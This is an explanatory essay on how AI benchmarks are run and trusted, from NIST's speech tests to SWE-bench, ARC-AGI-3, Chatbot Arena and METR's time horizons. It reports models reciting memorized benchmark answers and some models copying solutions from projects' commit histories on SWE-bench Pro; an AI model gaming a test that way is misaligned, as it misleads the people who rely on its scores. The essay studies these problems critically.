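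The sealed test still relied on some honesty from the laboratories. They ran their own systems on their own computers, and once they had the recordings, nothing physically stopped them from listening. In a trial round in early 1992, four laboratories received the test discs about a month before the workshop. A dishonest laboratory could have had somebody correct the system's output by ear. Later rounds used new sentences, so it would have had to cheat again each time, and colleagues might have wondered why they could not reproduce its success.

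### Word error rate

The laboratories competed mainly on word error rate. A person first writes down what the speaker said, which gives the reference transcript. The scoring software lines up the system's output with the reference and counts three kinds of error: substitutions (S), where the system has put one word in place of another, deletions (D), where it has missed a word, and insertions (I), where it has added one. If the reference contains N words, then, by the formula in NIST's *ASR Metrics*,

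word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a caller says "show me all the morning flights from Boston to Denver" and the system writes "show me all morning flights from Austin to the Denver". The system has deleted "the" before "morning", substituted "Austin" for "Boston" and inserted "the" before "Denver". That makes three errors in ten spoken words, or a word error rate of 30%. The rate can exceed 100%, because a system can insert any number of words. If the caller says "no" and the system writes "oh no go", it has made two insertions for one spoken word, and the rate is 200%.

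The formula counts every error equally. Confusing Boston with Austin would send the caller to the wrong airport, and losing "the" would do no harm, but each adds ten percentage points to the error rate. DARPA's programme therefore also tested understanding, using spontaneous questions about air travel and a database of flights (Wayne, 1991, *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs*). *Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments*, by Pallett, Garofolo and Fiscus, describes how NIST later expanded its measurements beyond word error rates to include tests of finding information in recordings and tracking topics in the news.

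Scoring also requires small decisions about convention. The software included a table of homophones, words such as "two" and "too" that sound the same, and the bureau revised it for the 1988 round. Who wrote the reference transcript also matters. In one collection of broadcasts, NIST found a 10.3% word error rate in the human-produced closed captions. It warned that speech recognition results on that collection were not directly comparable with those from its main broadcast news tests, because the transcripts, the selection of test material and the treatment of words all differed.

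The scores improved quickly. In a 1995 pilot test on episodes of the public radio business programme *Marketplace*, the best system had a word error rate of 27%. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports a lowest rate of 13.5% on English broadcast news, about a sixth lower than the previous year's 16.2%. Among systems that had to finish within ten times the length of the recording, the lowest rate was 16.1%. The figures come from different tests, since the pilot used a single programme and the later tests drew on a wider range of broadcasts. Fresh recordings protect against contamination, but they make comparisons between years less exact.

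### Why rivals accepted the score

DARPA's funding helps explain why laboratories accepted a common test. By 1991 the agency was funding ten groups in its spoken language programme, including BBN, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, SRI and the company Dragon Systems. A group that refused the test would have had to explain itself to its funder. But Wayne also thanks AT&T, whose own laboratory had once abandoned speech recognition, for taking part voluntarily. DARPA's funding probably brought in enough laboratories to make the results interesting, and outsiders then had their own reasons to find out how they compared.

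Competitors also had to trust the scorer not to favour one of them, and NIST had no speech recogniser in the contest. But NIST wasn't independent of DARPA. Pallett describes its work as part of the agency's programme, and DARPA would have liked to show its superiors that error rates were falling. The laboratories had less reason to worry about this than about favouritism, because a test that was too easy for everybody would not change the ranking much, but a sceptic in Congress would have had more reason to worry than they did.

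NIST could also make its decisions public. NIST (2000) published results for a test of telephone conversations on 5 April of that year, and a day later reported that BBN's entry contained a bug. It kept the faulty result in the release under the name "bbn1-bug", added another BBN submission, and included the company's final corrected run on 11 April. AT&T also submitted a corrected run, because its system had adapted wrongly to one conversation. NIST accepted these late entries but recorded each change in a public log, so rivals who thought second attempts unfair could see where they had been allowed.

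The tests worked as well as they did partly because people agreed on the right answers. Two people who transcribe the same recording will usually write nearly the same words, and they can replay it when they differ. A competent clerk can settle disputes about homophones or a faulty run.

Later events suggest that DARPA's money mattered more for the common testing procedure than for the metric. Large companies eventually invested far more in speech products than government grants could provide. According to *Datasets*, they now use proprietary data that outsiders know little about, and no major open benchmark supports the training of models that could compete with theirs. NIST's *Open Speech Analytic Technologies Evaluations* describes a series that began with a pilot in 2017 and added new tasks in 2020, but NIST now lists speech recognition evaluations among its past projects. The recordings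 could still be checked and a neutral scorer was still available, so the companies probably had less need of a common contest once they were paying for the work themselves. They kept the metric, however, and *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?* (Aksënova and Flynn, 2021) still calls word error rate the de facto standard.

### Whether the tests narrowed research

*Datasets* quotes Church's recollection that people who had objected to two tests a year began to evaluate themselves every hour. Frequent testing made small improvements easy to find. It may also have discouraged ideas that would have raised the error rate for a year or two before lowering it, since a group that pursued one would have looked bad to its funder and its rivals.

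Levinson (1995), in *Speech recognition technology*, made a version of this complaint while the tests were at their height. He was introducing two papers arguing that machines made only about ten times as many errors as people and that incremental improvements would close the gap. Levinson thought the gap was much larger and that the field needed a revolution in its thinking. He was at least partly right, because deep neural networks later replaced much of the technology of the 1990s. But researchers used the same kind of error-rate test to show that neural networks were better, so the tests did not keep the new method out. They may have delayed it, though this is hard to establish without a comparable field that didn't use such tests.

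Wayne and Liberman defended the common task method in a 2020 article. AAAI, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, introduced the article by claiming that the method was powerful, efficient and easy to administer, and that it helped produce the core technologies behind today's language products. AAAI also credited generous funding over several years, growing data sets and faster computers, so it is unclear from the programme's success how much the testing contributed. A more specific defence is that common data made it easier for groups to take part. A small group with an unusual idea could try it on the same recordings as BBN, and many groups participated in DARPA's language programmes without any funding.

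The choice of data can also narrow research unintentionally. DARPA's 1986 programme paid for TIMIT, one of the oldest speech benchmarks, which contains ten sentences from each of 630 speakers. Most were employees of Texas Instruments, about 70% were men, and the documentation records 578 as White and 26 as Black. Suppose a system has an error rate of 5% on 92% of the speech in a test and 15% on the remaining 8%, giving an overall rate of 5.8%. Halving the smaller group's error rate would lower the overall rate by 0.6 percentage points, but so would cutting the larger group's rate from 5% to about 4.35%. A laboratory that competed only on the overall rate would have no reason to prefer the first improvement, although it would matter far more to the speakers it helped.

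Evidence from later benchmarks suggests that the choice of tasks can also decide which model ranks first. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) re-ranked more than 55 models on each of the 70 possible combinations of four tasks from SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks. Six different models came first, depending on the combination. *The Benchmark Lottery* argues that researchers then put more work into the type of model that wins, which makes it look better still.

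*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) criticises the speech tests less than the benchmarks that followed them. Transcribing speech is a narrow, practical task, so people can check whether a test resembles the job they want done. Researchers later applied the same format to benchmarks such as ImageNet, in which models label pictures, and GLUE, a collection of language tasks. They treated high scores as progress towards general vision or general understanding of language. The paper argues that no finite data set can represent abilities that broad, and that such benchmarks encourage the glamorous claims DARPA's tests were supposed to prevent.

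## SWE-bench and ARC-AGI, tests that rival laboratories all report

Most benchmarks that AI developers quote today lack a neutral referee like the one DARPA's speech tests had in NIST. A company downloads a public set of tasks, runs its model on them in its own harness and announces the score. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, was the best-known coding test of this kind from August 2024 until early 2026. OpenAI helped make the test and competed on it, but later told others to stop using it.

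### How a SWE-bench problem works

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss its faults. Each problem starts from an issue, a user's description of a fault or missing feature, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The project's programmers have already resolved the issue through a pull request, a proposed change to the code that comes with new tests. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write its own change.

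Hidden tests then check whether the change works. Some of them fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. Others already pass on the old code and must keep passing, which catches a repair that breaks something else. The model solves the problem only if every test passes. Its change doesn't have to resemble the programmers' fix, which testers call the gold patch.

One SWE-bench problem comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Its login function queried the database even when nobody had supplied a username. The gold patch adds two lines that make the function stop early if the username or password is missing. A model could write the check differently and still pass if the function behaves as the hidden tests require.

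This design needs no human grader, and the problems come from real work. Its weakness is that programmers wrote the tests to check one particular change, not to judge every possible solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) lists the faults the company found in the original set. Some tests were so specific that they rejected correct repairs, some descriptions were too vague, and some tests passed or failed depending on the operating system.

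Faults like these mostly make a model look weaker than it is, and OpenAI had a safety reason to care about that. The company tracks how well models can act on their own under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the ability to complete software tasks unaided as a key part of the framework's "Medium" risk level for autonomy. A test that understated this ability could have let a model reach that level without anyone noticing. OpenAI therefore worked with the benchmark's creators to have software engineers review 1,699 problems, three engineers to each, and kept 500 of them.

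OpenAI wanted a SWE-bench score for its own risk assessments, and says the score then became a standard figure in announcements of new models. No regulator or funder required it. Developers seem to have little incentive to report most benchmarks just because others do, but the incentive was evidently strong for this one, probably because customers were buying the models to write code.

The developers drew on the same 500 problems but tested their models on them in different ways. SWE-bench's leaderboard for Verified ranks simple programs that call a model in a loop alongside elaborate systems that make several attempts and review them. Its creators added a separate "Bash Only" track for comparing the models themselves. Epoch AI runs only the 484 problems that work on its own infrastructure, and it substantially upgraded its harness in February 2026, so its scores from before and after the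 upgrade may not be comparable.

### OpenAI's audits

By early 2026 progress had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining problems were too hard for the models or were flawed. It had at least six experienced engineers examine each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems.

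The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the 138 problems, was that the tests required details the description never mentioned. In a problem from pylint, a program that checks code for errors, the hidden tests import a function named "get_annotation". A model that fixes the fault with a function of any other name fails before the tests have checked anything. In another 18.8%, the tests covered extra features that the description left out. One problem from the mathematics library sympy describes a single fault, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three.

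The 59.4% figure applies to the hardest quarter of the benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full 500, well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had earlier estimated with some confidence. The 16.4% is a minimum because OpenAI's engineers examined problems that a model had often failed, a method that is good at finding tests that reject correct work but tends to miss tests that accept bad work.

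If all 82 flawed problems were impossible, a model could score above 83.6% only by using memorized answers. GPT-5.2 showed signs of memorization when it solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description didn't call for, and the model recalled in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three produced details that they had almost certainly learned in training. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini reproduced a gold patch from only the problem's identification number. Because GPT-5 had been given the answers and could have revealed them, OpenAI used a further model to check for leaks and reviewed the published examples by hand. The exercise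 establishes that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how many points each gained as a result. If one laboratory's model gained more than another's, the ranking was wrong as well as the scores.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers do the same. Its rivals had reason to be wary of this advice, since a company can gain by retiring a test on which others have caught up with it. But OpenAI had helped to create the benchmark and used its own model as the first example of contamination. It also published evidence for particular problems, so anyone can check that the pylint tests import a function the description doesn't name. The overall rate of 59.4% is harder to check because it depends on the judgement of engineers OpenAI chose. Better support for the verdict than OpenAI's word comes from Epoch AI, which sells no model. It has since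 reviewed the benchmark itself and now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

Competitors are in some ways well placed to audit a benchmark, because they have the skill, the computing power and a motive to find faults that inflate a rival's score. But they lack the authority to act on the result. When NIST issued new sentences, every laboratory in DARPA's programme moved to the new test together. OpenAI could only make a recommendation, and a developer with a good score on SWE-bench Verified could keep quoting it.

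OpenAI recommended Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) as a replacement for Verified, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. Scale AI had promised harder and more varied tasks, with code that models had not seen, and OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of contamination than in Verified. But the leading models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited this benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%).

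The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro. The company had found that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes to the code.

Some of the broken tasks must be passable, because the best model passed 80.3% of the benchmark, and none could have passed more than 70% if 30% of the tasks rejected every correct answer. Some are too easy. The engineers named tests that barely check the requested feature as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. Because strict tests lower a score and lenient ones raise it, a reader can't correct a published score by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

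OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new problems for testing models, and it plans to invest in privately written benchmarks. That would reduce contamination, but it would also make the benchmarks harder for outsiders to check. Outsiders could confirm OpenAI's complaints about SWE-bench only because its problems were public.

### How much the harness and chance can change a score

Even if the problems were flawless, scores would still depend on the harness, the software around the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which testers kept the same model and changed only the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro in SEAL, a standard harness, and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product. Six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in SEAL, so changing the harness moved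 one model's score by almost twice the gap between first and sixth place.

| Benchmark | Model | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9% (SEAL) | 55.4% (Claude Code) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grok 4 | 58.6% (SWE-agent) | 72–75% (xAI's own harness) |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% (HAL Generalist) | 68% (SWE-agent) |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | GPT-5, medium effort | 12% (HAL Generalist) | 46% (SWE-agent) |

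Zhang and colleagues conclude that on long tasks, among models of similar ability, the harness often matters more than the model. The evidence is uneven. The SWE-bench Pro figures come from the leaderboard of a software vendor, Morph. The size of the effect also depends on which harnesses a tester includes, and no developer would sell a coding product in which its model solved only 12% of the problems. Restricting the claim to models of similar ability makes it easier to support, because the differences between those models are small.

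A large harness effect doesn't necessarily change a ranking. Suppose model A scores 50% in one harness and 60% in another, while model B scores 48% and 64%. The variance of the four scores is 44.75 squared percentage points. The average difference between the harnesses accounts for 42.25 of this, or 94%, and the average difference between the models for only 0.25. The remaining 2.25 is the interaction, which exists because the second harness raises B's score by 16 points and A's by only 10. This small interaction puts B ahead in the second harness. If that harness had raised both scores by 10 points, A would have led in both. Zhang and colleagues found such a reversal on SWE-bench Pro, where adding one search tool changed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

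They propose two remedies. Testers can run every model in the same harness, which gives a clean ranking that holds only for that harness, or they can run every model in several harnesses and report how much of the variation comes from each source. The second costs far more. Disclosing the harness is cheaper and already makes checking possible. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes how the nonprofit validated the set-up for its own SWE-bench Pro tests by running GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's coding harness and reproducing the scores OpenAI had reported, so for that one model CAIS and OpenAI used the same procedure as well as the same test.

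Repeating a test with the same settings can also change the score. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same model, MiniMax-M2.7. The benchmark has 95 tasks in which an agent uses tools on connected servers, and a language model judges the outcome. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

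The gap of 18.9 points between the best and worst runs is a little misleading, because a range tends to grow with the number of runs. The standard deviation of 5.4 points is more useful. It is close to the 4.7 points, or √(0.694 × 0.306 / 95), expected if each of the 95 tasks were an independent draw with a 69.4% chance of success. The difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 5.4 × √2, or 7.6 points, so a company that ran the test once and beat a rival's single run by five points would have learned very little about which model was better. Averaging 23 runs reduces the standard error to about 1.1 points, but few testers will pay for that many.

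Part of this variation comes from the agent, which may take a different route each time, and part from the scoring. The judge writes a new list of criteria for each task on every run, so the same work can pass on one run and fail on another. Vaghasiya and colleagues didn't separate the two sources, but they had experts review one set of 95 verdicts, and the experts disagreed with 29 of them.

Scoring by fixed rules avoids the changing criteria but introduces other mistakes. In another benchmark that Vaghasiya and colleagues audited, a customer wanted to cancel two flight bookings and asked what the others would cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the scoring program searched the reply for "1628", a total that included the cancelled bookings, and recorded a failure. Across four benchmarks, the experts disagreed with 92 of 496 verdicts. Vaghasiya and colleagues were introducing their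 own benchmark, so they had a reason to look hard for faults in the others, but an example like the flight bookings is easy to check.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is owned by ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation that François Chollet and Mike Knoop set up in 2024. ARC Prize keeps the scored tasks private and runs the models itself. The tasks are small turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to discover by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. Before the launch, about 500 members of the public played the games. For each level, ARC Prize set the human baseline at the median number of actions among those who completed it. A model's score depends on how its number of actions compares with that baseline, so a model that wastes actions on the way to finishing a level gets less credit.

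The ARC Prize foundation takes donations from AI laboratories, and its testing policy is meant to prevent conflicts of interest. The foundation discloses its donors and gives them no access to private tasks. Board members and staff with an interest in a laboratory take no part in decisions about its models. Three outside academics review the methods, though not each result. Because ARC Prize reaches the models over the companies' own connections, the companies could in principle keep the tasks. ARC Prize requires them to agree not to retain any data, but it calls this set of tasks "semi-private" because it accepts that some may leak anyway.

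The harness was still disputed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the official harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and left only its past actions and some brief notes. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping old moves, used compaction, which summarises a long conversation so that the model can continue. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

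In September 2026 ARC Prize tested the next model, GPT-6 Astra, under both conditions. Its Standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing memory, which for Astra meant retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs on the semi-private games, which the table lists with costs to the nearest thousand dollars:

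| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

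ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as the fair way to compare companies. Every model gets the same minimal interface and all the information it needs to solve the games, and has to select what to remember. The foundation thinks a future system with general intelligence should be able to do this. Scores are also harder to interpret if each company supplies its own adapter. A higher score might reflect a better model or better memory software, and outsiders can't easily tell which, because OpenAI doesn't let them see the reasoning that its adapter preserves.

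OpenAI defends its own settings as the ones its customers use. It trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and it argues that a harness that discards that reasoning does not test the product customers buy. The adapter was also cheaper at every level of effort, and it was about 3.66 times faster on the combinations of game and effort level that both harnesses solved.

The comparison with people also gives OpenAI some support. ARC Prize says it tries to test humans and machines the same way, and it treats a third harness, in which Astra could write and run code, as a different kind of test because the human players had no such tools. But the human players did remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. That is a reason to prefer the adapter when comparing models with people, though the need for equal conditions between OpenAI and Google is a reason to prefer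 the Standard harness.

ARC Prize decided to publish both results with clear labels, and its testing policy still provided for this in November 2026. This seems sensible, since the two sides were asking different questions. OpenAI got its preferred condition onto the leaderboard without replacing the common one. But labels only help if people repeat them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including the outlet's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the first figure came from the adapter and the second from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness alone, there was still a remarkable rise, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

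Comparing scores from different test conditions can also mislead people about rivals. Claude Opus 5 has an official score of 30.16%, but Strands Agents, which makes open-source harness software, claims 99.95% with the same model. This is a vendor's claim about its own product and doesn't carry the same weight as ARC Prize's results. If it is even roughly right, though, much of the gap between Opus 5 and Astra's best score comes from the harness.

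The results have other limits. ARC Prize runs each test only once. In the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with low effort, and one run isn't enough to tell whether that difference is real or due to chance. The policy also sets a limit of $10,000 per run, but all 12 Astra runs cost more than that, so the foundation evidently makes exceptions that its written rules don't mention.

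### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which started as an academic project in 2023, has no fixed questions to leak. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each player's strength from who beat whom. On the Elo scale, familiar from chess, the chance that model A beats model B is

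1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

so a lead of 21 points means winning about 53% of the votes, and a lead of 100 points about 64%.

A company can't memorise the answers because the prompts are always new, but it can enter many versions of a model and publish only the one that does best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta had 27 private versions on the Arena in March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. Google had ten between January and March, and academic laboratories had none. The paper's lead researchers work for Cohere, which competes with these companies and had entered its own models. They disclose this and say that their experience entering a model prompted the study.

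Choosing the best of many entries raises the score even if all the entries are equally good. If the 27 versions were identical in quality, their measured scores would still differ because each met a limited number of voters. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues secretly entered the same small model twice. It scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of about 21 points either way. If those margins are 95% intervals, the standard error of each score is about 21 / 1.96, or 10.7 points.

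A single entry then has a 2.5% chance of scoring more than 21 points above its true strength, and the chance that at least one of 27 does so is 1 − 0.975²⁷, or about 50%. The highest of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.0 standard errors above the mean, so the best version would score about 21 points too high by luck alone. That can move a model up several places, since the two identical entries were only 17 points apart and had four other models between them.

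In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the Arena, rejects much of the paper. It points out that the confidence intervals of the identical entries overlap, so the difference between them was ordinary noise. This is true, but a company that publishes only its best result benefits from that noise.

LMArena's objection to the size of the claimed effect is stronger. Singh and colleagues put the gain at about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another, both based on simulation. LMArena replied that the result depended entirely on how much variation Singh and colleagues had chosen to put in. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, reports a simulation of identical entries in which the effect was about a tenth of the size claimed. LMArena itself puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

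That figure fits the calculation above. The best of 50 equally good entries scores about 2.25 standard errors too high, so a gain of 11 points implies a standard error of about 5, roughly half the one in Cohere's experiment. Entries with more votes have smaller errors. With a standard error of 5, the best of Meta's 27 versions would have gained about 10 points by luck.

LMArena is also right that the bias fades as new people vote. If a model's score is 11 points too high after its first 3,000 votes, another 3,000 from people who had no part in the selection will cut the excess to about 5.5 points. But a score gets the most attention from companies and journalists on launch day, when few new votes have arrived.

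Different versions of a model also differ in quality, and LMArena thinks it is good if testing helps a company find the one people like best. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, their scores were 38 points apart. Whether such a gain is an improvement depends on whether Arena voters want what other users want. Singh and colleagues also trained a model on Arena data. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge, so the experiment can't establish what would happen with human voters. The experiment still suggests that a company can train for the Arena's kind of prompt without improving much at other tasks.

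The two sides also disagree about fairness. LMArena says that its rules on testing unreleased models have been public since March 2024, that any company may enter as many versions as the system can handle, and that it helped Cohere test nine. Singh and colleagues believe that only some companies knew they could test this way. They want the Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit each company to a few versions at a time, such as three.

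The operators have changed some of their rules. In April 2025 they said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to please voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Under its April 2026 policy, the site, now called Arena, requires a company to confirm in writing that the model it tested is identical to the one it will release, and removes the score if the two differ. This addresses the Llama 4 problem, but a company can still test many versions and choose among them. On that problem, LMArena promised in its 2025 reply that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. A company that tested exactly ten equally good versions would avoid the label, but its best entry would still score about 16 points too high at the precision of Cohere's experiment.

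## METR's time horizon as a common scale

Scores on SWE-bench Verified and ARC-AGI-3 can't sensibly be compared with each other, and both tests can saturate. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, tried to avoid both problems by measuring models in hours of human work. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only a few minutes for a task that takes a skilled person two hours, and the horizon doesn't measure how long the model can work unattended.

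### Timing people and fitting a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. One task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. A program scores every task.

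METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks without having worked on the projects before. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so a task that three people finished in one, two and four hours counts as a two-hour task. For 21 tasks METR's researchers estimated the time instead. They then ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a logistic curve:

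probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's horizon, and β describes how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability of success is 50%.

Two points determine such a curve. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that, on the original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. With logarithms to base 2, each unit is one doubling of task length, so the two horizons are 3.42 doublings apart. At 80% success, x is ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39, so β is 1.39 / 3.42, or about 0.41 per doubling. An eight-hour task is 0.73 doublings longer than the 50% horizon, so x is −0.73 × 0.41, or −0.30, and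 the predicted chance of success is 43%. The same curve gives 71% for a one-hour task and 22% for a 40-hour one.

Because this curve is shallow, a small change in the success rate changes the horizon a lot. If a better harness raised Opus 4.5's predicted success on a 289-minute task from 50% to 55%, the horizon would rise by 41%, to 407 minutes. Changing the harness has changed scores on coding benchmarks by more than five points.

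Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days (95% interval: 166 to 240 days) across models released from 2019 to early 2025. It rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. They were more confident in the growth rate than in any one model's horizon, because an unusually hard set of tasks would lower every model's horizon together. If the trend continued, a model would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) around the middle of 2029.

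### Users of the measure and their doubling times

The chart of these horizons has an audience well beyond researchers. The Indian Express's *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes Wall Street investors studying it for signs that the boom is fading, and says OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to outscore each other. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls it a key reference for the *International AI Safety Report*.

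Developers, government evaluators and forecasters use METR's time horizon for different purposes. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic used the trend in time horizons to suggest that in 2027 models could be capable of tasks that take a person weeks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, cited METR's 80% horizon in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), which is mainly about hacking. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, extrapolates from the horizon to estimate when AI could take over AI research.

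METR has also revised the trend. In January it released a second version of the measure, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks (METR, 2026). Its next set of results appeared in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that put the new doubling time at roughly 3.6 months and GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a human work week. Those two figures are third-hand, so they deserve less weight than the others in the table.

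| Who gave the estimate | What it covers | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025 | 50% horizon, 2019–2025 | 207 days |
| METR, January 2026 | 50% horizon, since 2023 | 131 days |
| METR, January 2026 | 50% horizon, since 2024 | 89 days |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Forecasters' estimate | 4 to 4.5 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, May 2026 | 80% horizon | 4.2 months |
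| Anthropic, June 2026 | Time horizon | About 4 months |
| Faisal, November 2026 | METR's November update | About 3.6 months |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of starting year, since growth was faster after 2023. This choice greatly affects forecasts. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in the January version. In a year, that would grow to about 18 hours if it doubled every 207 days, or about 91 hours if it doubled every 89 days.

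Most of these users take the horizons from METR. Even Epoch AI, which runs many benchmarks itself, copies them, according to its *METR Time Horizons*. Relying on METR avoids the disputes over harnesses that surround SWE-bench, because METR alone chooses the set-up. But when several institutions quote the same horizon, they don't independently confirm it. METR publishes its data and analysis code, so outsiders can refit the curves, but they can't repeat the whole test because METR keeps most of the tasks private to prevent contamination.

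METR, in turn, moved its tests in January from its own platform, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source system that the British institute developed. When METR ran the original tasks on both, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes on Vivaria and 164 on Inspect, while o3's was 94 on Vivaria and 78 on Inspect. METR found that o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better on Vivaria, but it attributed most of the changes in its January figures to the new tasks and to chance.

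### Corrections, long tasks and cheating

Changing the tasks moved some horizons further than changing the software did. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR acknowledged that the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two versions of the measure estimate slightly different quantities. According to the log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values when data are scarce. The correction reduced the figures for recent models by up to 20%, so horizons quoted from January were out of date even though the models had not changed.

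The larger problem is a shortage of very long tasks. To find where a model's success falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and by 2026 it was running out of them. The January version had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of these and estimated the times for the rest.

Timing people on such tasks is expensive. In the original study, 286 of the 558 human attempts on the longer tasks succeeded. At that rate, getting three successful timings of a 40-hour task would take about six attempts, or 240 hours of skilled work if failed attempts took as long as successful ones.

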